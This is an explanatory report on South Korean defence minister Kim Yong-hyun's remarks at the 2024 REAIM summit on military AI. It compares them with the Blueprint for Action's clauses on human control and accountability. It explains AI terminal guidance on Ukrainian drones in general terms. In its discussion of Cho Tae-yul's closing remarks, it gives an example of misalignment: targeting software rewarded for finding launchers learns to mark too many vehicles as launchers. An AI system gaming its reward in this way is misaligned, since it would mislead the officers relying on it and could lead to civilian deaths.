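# Kim Yong-hyun's remarks on military AI at the 2024 REAIM summit in Seoul

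## What was the Seoul summit, and who was Kim Yong-hyun when he spoke there?

The second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) took place in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. REAIM is a series of international meetings at which governments, companies and researchers discuss how armed forces should use artificial intelligence. The first took place in The Hague in 2023 and the third in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. The Seoul meeting ended with the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding document of 20 clauses that 61 states endorsed. Kim Yong-hyun had become South Korea's defence minister three days before the summit opened. He gave welcoming remarks at the opening session on 9 September and a keynote speech at a roundtable of ministers on 10 September.

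### Military AI and the search for rules

Military AI includes much more than robot weapons. Armed forces use machine learning, which is software that finds patterns in data, to mark likely targets in camera footage and to keep a drone on course after an enemy has jammed its radio link. Intelligence staff use it to sort satellite pictures and intercepted messages, which are far too numerous for people to read. Logistics staff can use it to forecast which engines will need repair and where fuel will run short. Decision-support systems combine reports from many sources and propose courses of action to a commander, who then chooses among them.

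The stakes differ a good deal across these uses. A bad forecast of spare parts wastes time and money, but civilians can die if software marks the wrong target, even when a person gives the order to fire, if that person has neither the time nor the information to check the target. For this reason, much of the debate is about human control, meaning people's ability to direct, supervise and stop a military system, and to make the decisions reserved for them. Accountability is the principle that identifiable people answer for what a military AI system does. Diplomats also distinguish misuse, which is harm that comes from how people use a system, from malfunction, where the system itself fails. Orders and training can help prevent misuse, while preventing malfunction depends more on design and testing. International humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought and includes the duty to distinguish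 civilians from combatants, applies to an army whatever tools it uses.

States already had a forum for discussing one part of the subject. On the summit's first day, the Reuters reporter Lee (2024) wrote in *South Korea summit to target 'blueprint' for using AI in the military* that members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, were discussing possible restrictions on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Talks on these weapons leave out most of the uses described above. Software that recommends a target to an officer is not an autonomous weapon on the usual definitions, and software that translates intercepted messages is not a weapon at all. The treaty's members also decide by consensus, so a single objecting government can hold up an agreement.

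Governments that wanted to discuss military uses of AI beyond weapons therefore looked outside the treaty talks. In 2023 the United States launched a declaration on responsible military use of AI, which Lee describes as covering these wider uses. By August 2024, 55 countries had endorsed it. REAIM, which began the same year as the declaration, differed from the treaty talks in what it covered and whom it invited. Private companies drive most of the technical development in this field and governments make most of the decisions about its military use, so the organisers wanted both to attend.

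The case for such rules considered both the dangers of military AI and the risks of not using it. At the Seoul roundtable, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, listed a lack of human judgment and control, malfunctions, and a lower threshold for violence among the problems that military AI raises. But he added that leaving an AI system unused can also have serious consequences for an armed force, according to the Korea Herald article *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (Ji, 2024). He concluded that armed forces should weigh development and deployment against thorough risk assessments, which trained AI experts and military personnel would carry out together. His position assumes that armed forces will adopt military AI and addresses how they should do so.

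### From The Hague to Seoul

The Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the first summit in The Hague. (Lee's dispatch mistakenly places it in Amsterdam.) The summit produced a "call to action" that the United States, China and other countries endorsed. Lee calls the text modest and notes that it carried no legal commitment, but few documents on military AI at the time had the endorsement of both the United States and China.

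The organisers wanted something more detailed for Seoul. A senior South Korean official told Reuters that the planned blueprint would set a minimum level of guard-rails and reflect principles that NATO, the United States and several other countries had already laid out. Cho Tae-yul, South Korea's foreign minister, said the discussions would cover legal reviews to ensure compliance with international law, and mechanisms to stop autonomous weapons from making life-and-death decisions without appropriate human oversight. The new forum thus included autonomous weapons among several issues, even though UN talks were already addressing them, but it still offered no means of enforcement.

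South Korea, the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom hosted the second summit. The first four sent their defence ministers, and Britain sent a senior defence official, Paul Lincoln. South Korea's foreign and defence ministries organised the event together, so Kim spoke as one of the hosts and had a stake in its success.

Diplomats call a meeting of this type "track 1.5", meaning it falls between official negotiations (track 1) and private discussions among experts (track 2). Government delegations attended alongside people from industry, universities and international organisations, and the organisers listed young people among those invited. *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Republic of Korea, 2024) lists three plenary panels and 47 associated breakout sessions over the two days.

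The first plenary was on the effects of AI on international peace and security. Participants discussed how AI might change the course of conflicts, whether it could help weapons of mass destruction spread, and the benefits and risks of military AI. The second was on responsible application, and its task was to identify key principles and then find ways to turn general principles into concrete actions. The third was on future governance, including the form international rules and cooperation might take.

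Two special sessions covered the technology. In one, experts from companies and universities explained what policymakers should understand about AI. In the other, engineers discussed how to implement a policy on responsible use in a working system. Korean companies also ran an exhibition with demonstrations in the lobby of the Lotte Hotel Seoul. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs notes that the companies used it to promote their products to visitors from around the world, so the summit served South Korea's defence industry as well as its diplomacy.

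In the ministers' segment on 10 September, Cho chaired a roundtable with representatives of more than 90 states, and Kim gave the keynote speech. The representatives set out their national views on general approaches and priorities, concerns and challenges, and the prospects for international cooperation. At the closing session immediately afterwards, the 61 states endorsed the Blueprint for Action. China took part in the roundtable but chose not to endorse the document, although it had endorsed the call to action the year before.

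Reports of the summit's size differ slightly because officials could only count registrations on the first day. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Republic of Korea, wrote in *The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024 Opening Session* that more than 2,000 people had registered, including delegations from more than 90 countries, and Reuters gave "about 2,000". The better measure of attendance is the ministry's final count of 1,952 participants from 96 countries, including 38 ministerial-level officials, which Ji reported after the summit closed.

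The hosts meant REAIM to feed into the work of the United Nations, not replace it. The foreign ministry had announced the week before that it would take follow-up discussions on the Blueprint to the UN General Assembly session opening later in September. Kenya's defence minister, Soipan Tuya, told the roundtable that her country would join the Netherlands and South Korea in a core group preparing the first UN resolution on responsible AI in the military domain. A smaller and more mixed gathering would thus work out language before the full UN membership took up the subject in the General Assembly.

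### Kim Yong-hyun in September 2024

Kim was 65 at the time of the summit and had spent most of his life in the army. He graduated from the Korea Military Academy in 1982, commanded the 17th Infantry Division from 2010 to 2012, and became chief director of operations at the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 2015. He left the army in 2017 as a three-star lieutenant general. He headed the Presidential Security Service, which protects South Korea's president, from May 2022 until he became minister. The posts he was known for were in command, operations and security, not technology.

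Kim was also close to President Yoon Suk Yeol. They had attended the same high school, one year apart, and had become friends again before Yoon ran for office. Yoon named him defence minister on 12 August 2024. At the confirmation hearing on 2 September, opposition lawmakers focused on Kim's ties to Yoon and his role in moving the presidential office. Kim succeeded Shin Won-sik on Friday 6 September and gave his welcoming remarks at the summit the following Monday.

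Kim's short time in office suggests that his remarks state the policy of the ministry and the government more than views he had worked out himself. This is an inference, since no public record names the person who drafted either speech. A conference with five host governments and 47 breakout sessions takes months to prepare, and nearly all of that work must have been done under his predecessor. The government had also already settled its position. Yoon had put forward digital initiatives in New York in 2022 and in Paris in 2023, and South Korea had hosted the AI Seoul Summit, a separate meeting, in May 2024. Hosting REAIM was part of the same effort to give the country a leading role in AI governance.

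In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account of the opening session, Cho named a "balanced understanding" of AI's impact as one of the summit's purposes, and Kim called for a balanced understanding of its responsible use. The shared phrase is further evidence that the two ministers were probably working from an agreed position. That evidence is limited, though, because the ministry summarised both speeches and may have supplied the phrase itself.

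The inference has limits, because a minister can change a draft, and a striking comparison or example may well be his own even if the policy around it is not. When a serving defence minister addresses foreign governments at an event his own ministry is hosting, they will take what he says as his country's position, whoever wrote it. The remarks are therefore fairly good evidence of what the South Korean defence ministry was ready to say in public in September 2024, but rather poor evidence of Kim's personal views on AI.

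Kim held the office for only three months. Yoon declared martial law on 3 December 2024 on Kim's recommendation, lawmakers voted it down within hours, and Kim resigned on 5 December. Courts have since convicted him in four cases, all concerning martial law, the preparations for it or its aftermath. In the main case, a Seoul court sentenced him in February 2026 to 30 years in prison for his part in an insurrection. An appeal ruling is due on 26 January 2027, according to the News1 reporter 한 (2026), in *[12·3 계엄 2년] '내란 우두머리' 1심 무기징역 윤석열…한덕수는 파기환송*. The second case concerns drone flights to Pyongyang in October 2024, which prosecutors said were meant to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. Kim received 30 years in June 2026, and the Seoul High Court reduced the term to 23 years on 4 December 2026, as Yonhap reported in *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over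 NK drone incursion charges* (2026). The judges found that a risk of armed conflict was not in itself actual harm to the country's military interests, and they treated the flights as a single act that broke two laws, so only the heavier offence set the penalty, according to 박 (2026), in *윤석열 '평양 무인기' 2심에서 징역 23년, 7년 줄었다*; it was not clear that day whether Yoon's side or the prosecutors would appeal to the Supreme Court. In the third case, Kim received three years on 19 May 2026 for offences that included ordering a civilian aide to destroy martial law documents, as 홍 (2026) reported in *[종합] 김용현, '증거인멸 교사'로 징역 3년 추가…"계엄 진실 발견 어렵게 돼"*. At the latest reported stage of that case, in August, prosecutors asked the appeal court for a five-year term, according to 이데일리's *'비화폰 빼돌리고 증거인멸' 김용현 2심…특검 "징역 5년 선고해달라"* (2026). In the fourth case, the latest reported ruling is from 19 June 2026, when a trial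 court sentenced him to three years for revealing the identities of intelligence officers to a civilian, according to Hürriyet Daily News, in *Ex-minister in S Korea jailed for martial law fiasco role*.

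## What is Kim on record as saying about military AI and North Korea?

Kim's published comments on military AI at the summit total five or six sentences, all from his welcoming remarks on 9 September. He said that AI greatly improves what armed forces can do, gave a Ukrainian drone as his example, warned that the technology can also cause harm, and called for standards that his ministry would work with other states to uphold. He does not mention human control, accountability or North Korea in the published quotations. Searches in Korean and English found no full text or video of these remarks, and no account of what he said in his keynote speech the next day. Korean newspapers and broadcasters may have reported more than these searches found.

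### The Ukrainian drone

Kim said AI "is dramatically enhancing operational capabilities", in the translation given in The Korea Times' *Global summit in Seoul calls for guardrails for military use of AI* (2024). Operational capabilities can mean almost anything a force does in the field, from finding targets to moving fuel, and the quotations do not show which uses he had in mind.

His one recorded example came from the war in Ukraine. Lee quoted him as saying that "an AI-applied Ukrainian drone functioned as David's slingshot". In the biblical story, the shepherd David kills the giant Goliath with a sling, so the comparison casts Ukraine as the weaker side, making up for its weakness with a cheap weapon and good aim. Kim did not name the drone or the attack. Lee's own explanation of the remark was that Ukraine hoped AI would help its drones overcome signal jamming and fly in larger groups.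 Kim is not quoted describing how the technology works.

Jamming matters because most small attack drones depend on a radio link. A camera on the drone sends live video to a pilot, who steers by sending commands back. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies until the real signals can't be picked out. The link often fails near the end of the flight, when the drone is close to the jammers around its target and so low that hills and trees also block the signal. Without commands, an ordinary drone drifts off course or crashes.

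AI helps by taking over this last stretch, which engineers call terminal guidance. The pilot picks out a target while the video is still arriving. Software on the drone then finds the same object in each new camera frame and steers to keep it in the centre of the view, which requires no radio link. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video of this sequence. The drone loses its signal several times early in the video. At 56 seconds the display shows a menu of guidance prompts and a message that the drone is awaiting target confirmation, and by 1 minute 2 seconds it has locked on. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot described a 20-kilometre strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank and said his team "simply could not hit it" without the extra guidance.

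In this arrangement a person still chooses the target, but once the link is lost, nobody can call the drone off if a civilian car pulls up beside the tank. Kim's example of what AI can do for an army is therefore also a case in which human control ends some seconds before the weapon strikes, and he is not on record as commenting on that.

The image was also somewhat ahead of events. According to an estimate in GZERO Media's *Ukraine aims to produce game-changing drones*, Ukrainian drones were hitting their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time, and AI might raise the figure to 80 per cent, though it had not yet done so. The website Trench Art dates the first large-scale use of AI targeting on short-range drones to 2025, months after Kim spoke. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, titled its survey of the field *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. *Ukraine's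 Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes AI as improving particular functions, such as recognising targets, tracking them and navigating the last mile, without making the whole system autonomous.

Later events have strengthened Kim's comparison with David. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had fired more than 10,000 Hornet drones at targets inside Russia in three months, and that most of those strikes used AI guidance. The Hornet has a range of more than 200 kilometres. The comparison is still weak in one respect, because Russia is also developing AI drones, which reduces Ukraine's advantage.

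### The "double-edged sword"

After praising the technology, Kim called it a double-edged sword. Every account of the speech includes this phrase, but the accounts differ on the downside he described. Besides the reports already mentioned, English versions appear in The Asia Business Daily's *"Military Use of AI is a Double-Edged Sword"… Opening of REAIM Conference* (2024) and in *The military application of AI is a double-edged sword... requiring global cooperation* (2024), an article that South Korea's Ministry of National Defense released from its own newspaper, the Korea Defense Daily.

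| Account | Cause of the harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lee (Reuters) | "abuse" | "damage" |
| The Korea Times | AI, "if misused" | "harm" |
| The Asia Business Daily | "misuse" | "harm" |
| South Korea's Ministry of National Defense | "misuse" | "severe consequences" |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Republic of Korea | "abuse and misuse" | "unintended consequences" |

These look like separate translations of one Korean sentence, though it is impossible to be sure which is closest without the original. Korean has a common compound, *onamyong* (오남용), that joins the words for misuse and abuse. If Kim used it, a translator could fairly choose either English word or both, which would be enough to explain the first column of the table. This is a guess based on the English versions, but it shows why it would be unsafe to base an argument on the difference between "abuse", which suggests a wrongdoer,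 and "misuse", which can include an honest mistake.

The differences in the last column matter more. "Harm" and "damage" mean much the same thing here, but "severe" describes how bad the result is and "unintended" describes whether anyone wanted it. Each of these stronger descriptions appears in only one account, and both accounts come from ministries summarising a speech by one of the summit's hosts. "Unintended consequences" may be the foreign ministry's own phrase, since a previous foreign minister had used it about AI at the first REAIM summit. The safest reading is that military AI can do harm if people use it wrongly, which all five accounts support.

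All five also attribute the harm to how AI is used. None reports Kim warning of malfunction, although *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* records that the Dutch defence minister did so at the next day's roundtable.

Kim named misuse as a risk and is not known to have named malfunction. That doesn't show he thought malfunction unimportant, because reporters took one sentence on risk from a speech of unknown length, and he may have said more. The two kinds of harm can also be hard to separate. Suppose a drone with terminal guidance loses its link and its software then mistakes a tractor for the tank the pilot had marked. That is a malfunction, but it is also misuse if the commander knew that the software confused tractors with tanks and sent the drone over farmland anyway. A broad notion of misuse could therefore include fielding a weapon without enough testing, though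 the quotations don't show whether Kim meant the term that broadly.

### The call for standards

As a remedy, Kim proposed "thorough standards and norms" for the military use of AI, a phrase quoted in both The Korea Times and The Asia Business Daily. The Korea Times also reports a pledge that the defence ministry would keep working closely with other countries to ensure that users of AI strictly follow ethical standards.

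Kim's pledge commits the ministry to cooperation but not to any limit on South Korea's own weapons. In the quotations, he does not say what the standards should contain, who should write them or whether they should be binding. He spoke of ethics, and no report has him mentioning international humanitarian law, although his fellow host Cho Tae-yul spoke of legal reviews the same day. Ethical standards could include human control and accountability, as many statements on military AI do, but Kim mentions neither in the quoted sentence.

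The two ministries' accounts omit the call for standards and instead have Kim asking for balance and international cooperation. The foreign ministry's phrase was "balanced understanding", while the Korea Defense Daily, the defence ministry's newspaper, quotes him as wanting "a balanced approach to responsible AI use in the military". The difference is not trivial, because a balanced understanding means knowing both the benefits and the risks, while a balanced approach is a way of acting. Still, the newspaper printed its version as a direct quotation, which makes it more likely that Kim did say something about balance and that the foreign ministry didn't add the idea itself. The two ministries ran the event together and may have worked from the same press material, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent reporters would be.

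Kim also toured the exhibition. A photograph in the Korea Defense Daily shows him and Cho watching a demonstration of autonomous exploration robots at the stand of the Agency for Defense Development, the state's weapons research body. That afternoon he met the Dutch and Singaporean defence ministers, who were also in Seoul for the summit. The newspaper reports that they discussed subjects including security, defence cooperation and the defence industry, but does not mention AI.

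### The keynote speech of 10 September

Kim's second speech was presumably the more important one, since he gave it at the ministers' roundtable, just before the session that endorsed the Blueprint for Action. In its account of the summit's outcome, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Republic of Korea, says only that he delivered a keynote. The Korea Herald's report on the roundtable quotes the Dutch and Kenyan ministers at some length but mentions Kim only in the caption to a group photograph.

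No other details of the speech's content turned up in either language. The foreign ministry's list of the roundtable's three broad topics is not a reliable outline of it. Although a keynote usually introduces the discussion that follows, the list describes a conversation among some 90 delegations and would fit almost any speech on the subject. If Kim set out a position on human control or accountability in Seoul, he most likely did so in this speech.

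### North Korea

In the published parts of his welcoming remarks, Kim did not mention North Korea, although he was defence minister of a country that has never signed a peace treaty with its nuclear-armed neighbour. The only war he mentioned was the one in Ukraine. No report has him applying his slingshot comparison to Korea, and it is not obvious which Korea would be David, since the South has by far the richer economy but the North has nuclear weapons.

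Two days later, on 11 September, he spoke at length about North Korea in the same hotel, at the Seoul Defense Dialogue, an annual security conference that his ministry hosts. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yong-hyun*, he said the fundamental answer to the North's nuclear weapons, missiles and human rights abuses was a "free and unified Korean Peninsula". He said South Korea would spread the value of freedom to the North so that people there would come to want reunification. He criticised Pyongyang for launching ballistic missiles, carrying out cyberattacks, jamming GPS signals and floating balloons full of rubbish across the border, and he condemned its military cooperation with Russia.

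That report does not mention AI. Neither does *Defense Minister Kim Yong Hyun meets with defense ministers* (2024), the South Korean Ministry of National Defense's account of his meetings at the same conference with NATO's Admiral Rob Bauer and a series of defence ministers. Two days before he complained about North Korean jamming, Kim had praised a drone promoted for its ability to cope with jamming. GPS jamming disrupts satellite navigation rather than a pilot's radio link, but a drone that steers by its own camera can work around the loss of either. Kim could have used this to argue that AI would help South Korea against the North, but there is no record that he did.

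At his inauguration on 6 September, Kim warned that any North Korean provocation would bring severe consequences and named a military driven by science and technology as one of his aims, according to the South Korean Ministry of National Defense's *Any provocation from North Korea will result in severe consequences* (2024). This suggests, but does not prove, that he saw technology as part of the response to North Korea.

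A different South Korean minister did connect AI with North Korea at a REAIM summit. Park Jin, then foreign minister, closed the 2023 meeting in The Hague by urging governments to prevent wrong uses of military AI before it was too late. He added that this mattered especially for Korea, which was "facing a real threat from North Korea", citing the North's nuclear and missile programmes (Park 2023, *Closing Remarks by H.E. Park Jin*). Park did not claim that the North was using AI in its weapons, or explain why the North Korean threat made preventing misuse more important. He may have meant that AI would make North Korean weapons more dangerous, or that a new source of instability would be especially harmful to a country already under threat. He said control would be difficult because AI is mostly invisible software and countries that lack it will resist rules that might stop them from catching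 up.

Park's remark is good evidence that the South Korean government had publicly linked military AI and North Korea 19 months before the Seoul summit, but it is not evidence of what Kim said or thought.

### Why South Korea wants military AI

The government's motives are much better documented than Kim's. Suon Choi, a research fellow at the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses and a former defence ministry adviser, describes three of them in *South Korean Military-AI Integration* (2026): North Korea's growing nuclear and missile forces, a shortage of young men to conscript, and the planned transfer of wartime command from the United States to South Korea.

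South Korea has a shortage of recruits. It had about 560,000 troops on active duty in 2019 and 450,000 in July 2025, a fall of a fifth, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). Ahn Gyu-back, the current defence minister, says it has become "physically impossible" to line the border fence with soldiers as the army used to. At front-line units such as the 22nd Infantry Division, AI now analyses surveillance footage that sentries would otherwise have to watch. The army also wants to use AI and robots in maintenance, logistics and medical services, according to *South Korean Army seeks to adopt AI, robotics in combat support* (Hwang, 2026).

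If war broke out now, an American general would lead the combined South Korean and American forces. South Korea's government hopes to take over that role in 2028. It is upgrading the allies' joint command system with software that analyses the situation and supports commanders' decisions, and the military expects the upgraded system to be working by 2029.

South Korea relies on what it calls a three-axis system to counter North Korea's missiles. The first part, Kill Chain, is meant to destroy missiles before the North can launch them. The second intercepts those already in flight, and the third threatens massive retaliation. Choi describes a purpose for AI in each part. In Kill Chain, it would find and track launchers and shorten the time needed to decide on a strike. In the second part, it would predict a missile's path and assign interceptors, and in the third, it would choose targets for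 retaliation and assess the damage. The defence ministry's *「Defense Innovation 4.0」Fostering Robust Armed Forces of AI Science and Technology* also presents AI as a way to strengthen this system.

Choi argues that South Korea has reason to sponsor rules on military AI despite these motives, because the same systems could make a war more likely. Imperfect software may misread what the North is doing, and faster decisions leave less time for the two sides to communicate in a crisis. An attack on a single hub can also cripple a heavily networked force, so Seoul or Washington might mistake a limited attack on a hub for the start of a much larger one. The most serious risk is nuclear. If North Korea's leaders believe that AI lets the South find and destroy their arsenal, they may decide to use their nuclear weapons before they lose them.

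Choi therefore wants South Korea and the United States to agree on safeguards and, as far as possible, to seek crisis communications with Pyongyang. She also proposes that Seoul use its standing from REAIM to set international standards that would put indirect pressure on the North. This second proposal is the weakest part of the case, because the Blueprint is not binding and even China declined to endorse it. The argument for South Korean restraint holds even if the North does not cooperate, because Seoul would still gain from avoiding a false alarm.

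Kill Chain is more useful the faster it works, but this still conflicts with the time people need to check a target or question a warning. A general commitment to responsible use does not specify how many minutes an officer should have. A ban on misuse would not settle this either, because most of the dangers Choi describes could arise from a software error, or from a system that works exactly as its designers intended while its operators follow orders.

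## How do his remarks compare with what the summit agreed on human control and accountability?

Kim is not known to have mentioned human control or accountability, and the Blueprint for Action has clauses on both. His recorded remarks are consistent with the Blueprint but far less specific. He praised AI's military value, warned of misuse and called for standards, all of which the Blueprint also covers.

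### The principles in the Blueprint

The Readable's *Full statement* (2024) reproduces the text that the South Korean government released on the closing day. In clause 9(c), the 61 states agreed that people answer for how they use military AI and for its effects, and that "responsibility and accountability can never be transferred to machines". In clause 9(e), they agreed that "appropriate human involvement" is needed in developing, deploying and using such systems, including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force.

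In clause 5, the states stressed the need to stop AI from helping governments or terrorist groups acquire weapons of mass destruction. They also called it "especially crucial" that people keep control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. Under clause 7, armed forces must develop and use AI in accordance with international law, including international humanitarian law where it applies.

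### What the principles mean for one proposed target

Suppose South Korea is at war with the North. Software that analyses drone and satellite images identifies a lorry beside a village school as a mobile missile launcher, with a probability of 87 per cent, and proposes a strike. The officer at the screen expects the lorry to leave within four minutes. Clause 4 lists such decision-support systems for combat among the uses of AI that deserve particular attention.

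Humanitarian law requires the officer to judge whether the lorry is a military target, and whether the likely harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. The software's figure helps with the first judgement but doesn't settle it, because the law sets no percentage at which a lorry becomes a target. The figure doesn't help with the second judgement, which depends on who is in the school.

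The law also obliges many states to review new weapons before using them. In *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (RSIS, 2025), Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore sees two problems with relying on this duty. Few countries can carry out such reviews, and AI is not a countable, physical weapon like a missile. A government could decide that software which only proposes targets is not a weapon, and so never review it.

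The requirement for human involvement is easy to meet on paper, since the officer has to approve the strike. It is harder to judge whether that involvement is "appropriate". An officer who can open the images, call another analyst and refuse without penalty is exercising judgement, but one who is approving the fortieth proposal of the night, with seconds left to decide, may only be confirming the software's choice. A government could call either arrangement appropriate. Clause 9(f) narrows the choice a little by stating that personnel should be able to understand, explain and trace what a system produces. A figure of 87 per cent alone would not meet that standard, but no clause sets a minimum time for the officer's check.

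If the lorry turns out to be a water tanker, clause 9(c) does not let the officer blame the computer, but it does not specify which person is responsible. The officer relied on a tool her superiors had told her to trust. Her commander chose a procedure that left her four minutes. The engineers may have trained the software on pictures that included no water tankers, and a ministry official accepted their test results. Each of them could reasonably blame another. In clause 10 the states promised only to discuss "clear accountability frameworks", among other measures.

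The nuclear clause hardly applies here, which is a serious gap for Korea. South Korea has no nuclear weapons, so firing a conventional missile at the lorry is not a decision to use nuclear weapons. Yet the launcher might carry a nuclear warhead, and Choi warns that North Korea's leaders may use their arsenal early if they fear losing it. The clause would apply to a nuclear-armed state whose software reported an incoming attack, because it covers the information behind a launch decision as well as the launch. The rule against spreading weapons of mass destruction concerns cases such as software that could help a terrorist group make a chemical weapon, so it does not apply to the lorry.

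### Kim, Cho and Brekelmans compared

The table compares the Blueprint with the recorded words of three ministers at the summit. Both of Cho's speeches are public in full, so "no" in his column means he did not raise the subject in either. Only extracts are available for Kim and Brekelmans, so "not reported" may mean that journalists left a remark out.

| Subject | Blueprint | Kim | Cho | Brekelmans |
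|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Clauses 3 and 6 | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Malfunction or bias | Clauses 3 and 9(d) | Not reported | Bias and misalignment | Malfunction |
| Escalation | Clause 3 | Not reported | Yes | Lower threshold for violence |
| Human control | Clauses 5 and 9(e) | Not reported | Oversight of life-and-death decisions | Yes |
| International law | Clauses 7 and 9(b) | Not reported | Legal reviews | Legal questions in general |
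| Accountability | Clause 9(c) | Not reported | No | Not reported |
| Spread of weapons of mass destruction | Clause 5 | Not reported | Yes | Not reported |
| Control of nuclear weapons | Clause 5 | Not reported | No | Not reported |
| Cost of not using AI | No | Not reported | No | Yes |

Kim came closest to the Blueprint's wording when he asked for "standards and norms", which clause 8 lists among the things states should establish to ensure responsible use. His call for ethical standards matches clause 9(a), under which AI applications should be "ethical and human-centric". Since his ministry helped to organise the summit, whoever wrote the speech had probably seen a draft of the Blueprint. But these two clauses are among the Blueprint's most general, and a government could endorse both without changing how its officers approve a target.

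There is weak evidence that Kim also spoke about malfunction. In the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024), Woojoo Hong follows Kim's phrase "double-edged sword" with examples of benefits and dangers, including a malfunction that makes an unintended war more likely. But Hong puts only the phrase itself in quotation marks, and the examples read more like an explanation for Canadian readers than a summary of the speech.

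Foreign Minister Cho Tae-yul was much more specific. In *Opening Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul* (2024), he said that AI must not contribute to the spread of weapons of mass destruction or threaten human civilisation. He recalled that states adopted the Geneva Conventions, the core treaties of humanitarian law, only after world wars had killed countless people, and he wanted norms for AI before it was too late.

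In his *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul* (2024), Cho named three dangers that could all arise with the lorry. One was unintended escalation, which would follow if the North mistook a strike on a water tanker for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. Another was failure caused by bias, where a system consistently gets certain kinds of case wrong. For example, software trained mostly on summer pictures might misread vehicles under snow. The third was "potentially devastating misalignment with human intent", where a system pursues a goal other than the one people meant to give it. If engineers reward software for the number of launchers it finds, it may learn to mark too many lorries as launchers.

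Bias and misalignment go beyond the misuse that Kim is known to have warned about. But the two ministers did not necessarily disagree. Cho also said that "our will and choices", not the technology, would determine the future, which is close to Kim's emphasis on how people use AI.

Accountability is missing from all three ministers' columns. Cho asked delegates to work out what it means to be "responsible", but he did not say who should answer for a system's mistakes. Kim's silence on this is unremarkable, since even the summit's most detailed speaker on record left the subject to the Blueprint.

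Unlike both Koreans, Brekelmans considered the harm that could come from not deploying AI. His argument is strongest where going without AI would be worse. Without software, the officer might have to judge the lorry from a single blurred image, or might miss a real launcher that then fired on a city. The states likewise recognised in clause 2 that greater precision can help to protect civilians. But the same argument can justify fielding a system too early, which is presumably why Brekelmans tied it to risk assessments. Kim's story of the Ukrainian drone supports the argument too, because it is about a weaker army that would be worse off without AI. He is not on record as drawing that conclusion or adding Brekelmans's condition.

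### Criticism and the organisers' reply

The main complaint about the Blueprint is that it is vague and non-binding. Three of its 20 clauses open with the word "commit", and in these, states commit to further discussion, cooperation on capacity-building, and continued dialogue, but not to testing AI systems or training officers.

Harjani considers the document a step forward and welcomes its language on nuclear weapons, legal review and data. He objects that it lacks guidance on implementation, an institution to support it, and funding. He proposes working groups on particular issues, each led by one of the five host countries, and more funding for the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body that the Netherlands set up after the first summit. He also notes that only three members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had endorsed the text by January 2025: Singapore, Brunei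 and the Philippines.

About 30 states that sent representatives to the summit, including China, did not endorse its blueprint, according to Lee in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada also names India and Israel among the states that did not endorse it. The organisers did not invite Russia after its invasion of Ukraine. Hong suggests that China may have declined because it did not want to limit itself while competing with the United States, and because it prefers rules made at the UN to agreements it regards as Western.

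Responding to the charge of vagueness, Brekelmans told Reuters that the first summit had been about shared understanding and "now we are getting more towards action". He gave risk assessments, human control and confidence-building measures between states as examples. The text only partly supports this. It covers human control, and clause 11 encourages confidence-building, but no clause sets out what a risk assessment should contain or requires anyone to carry one out.

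On the missing states, Brekelmans said that "we will never have the whole world on board" and called non-compliance a complicated dilemma. Giacomo Persi Paoli, of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), gave a better defence of the Blueprint, calling it an incremental step and warning that many countries would refuse to engage if the process moved too fast. On this view, the Blueprint had to be vague to win 61 endorsements.

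### A Coruña and the "Pathways to Action"

The third summit, in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, tested Persi Paoli's warning. Its outcome document, "Pathways to Action" (REAIM, 2026), is more detailed than the Blueprint on most of the points that the lorry case left open. Under paragraph 12, decision-support systems should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and the appropriate degree of human involvement depends on the situation, the task, the technology and the people, including their training and fatigue. An officer on her fortieth proposal of the night could therefore reasonably object that the arrangement was inappropriate, though the paragraph still sets no minimum time.

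The new text also has more on accountability. It covers failures to act as well as actions, and warns against "accountability gaps", where no one answers for a result. It recommends that armed forces keep audit trails, set clear chains of command so that individuals are responsible, and consider digital forensics and reviews after an operation. Such records would let investigators find out whether the engineers, the commander or the officer made the mistake about the water tanker. Paragraph 14 calls on states to consider risk assessments before deploying a system, so Brekelmans's description of the 2024 text fits the 2026 text better.

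Fewer states endorsed the A Coruña document than the Blueprint. Waldersee (2026) reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed it on the day, and that the United States and China did not. The total later rose to 45, counting the names in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), compared with 61 for the Blueprint. South Korea endorsed both. A UNIDIR researcher who had advised on the process told Waldersee that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, which supports Persi Paoli's view. But delegates also blamed tensions between the United States and Europe, so the drop in support can't be attributed to the wording alone.

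Brekelmans spoke there of a "prisoner's dilemma", in which every government might be better off if all accepted limits, but each fears falling behind if it accepts them and its adversaries do not. He was more pessimistic about the problem there than in Seoul, where he stressed progress.

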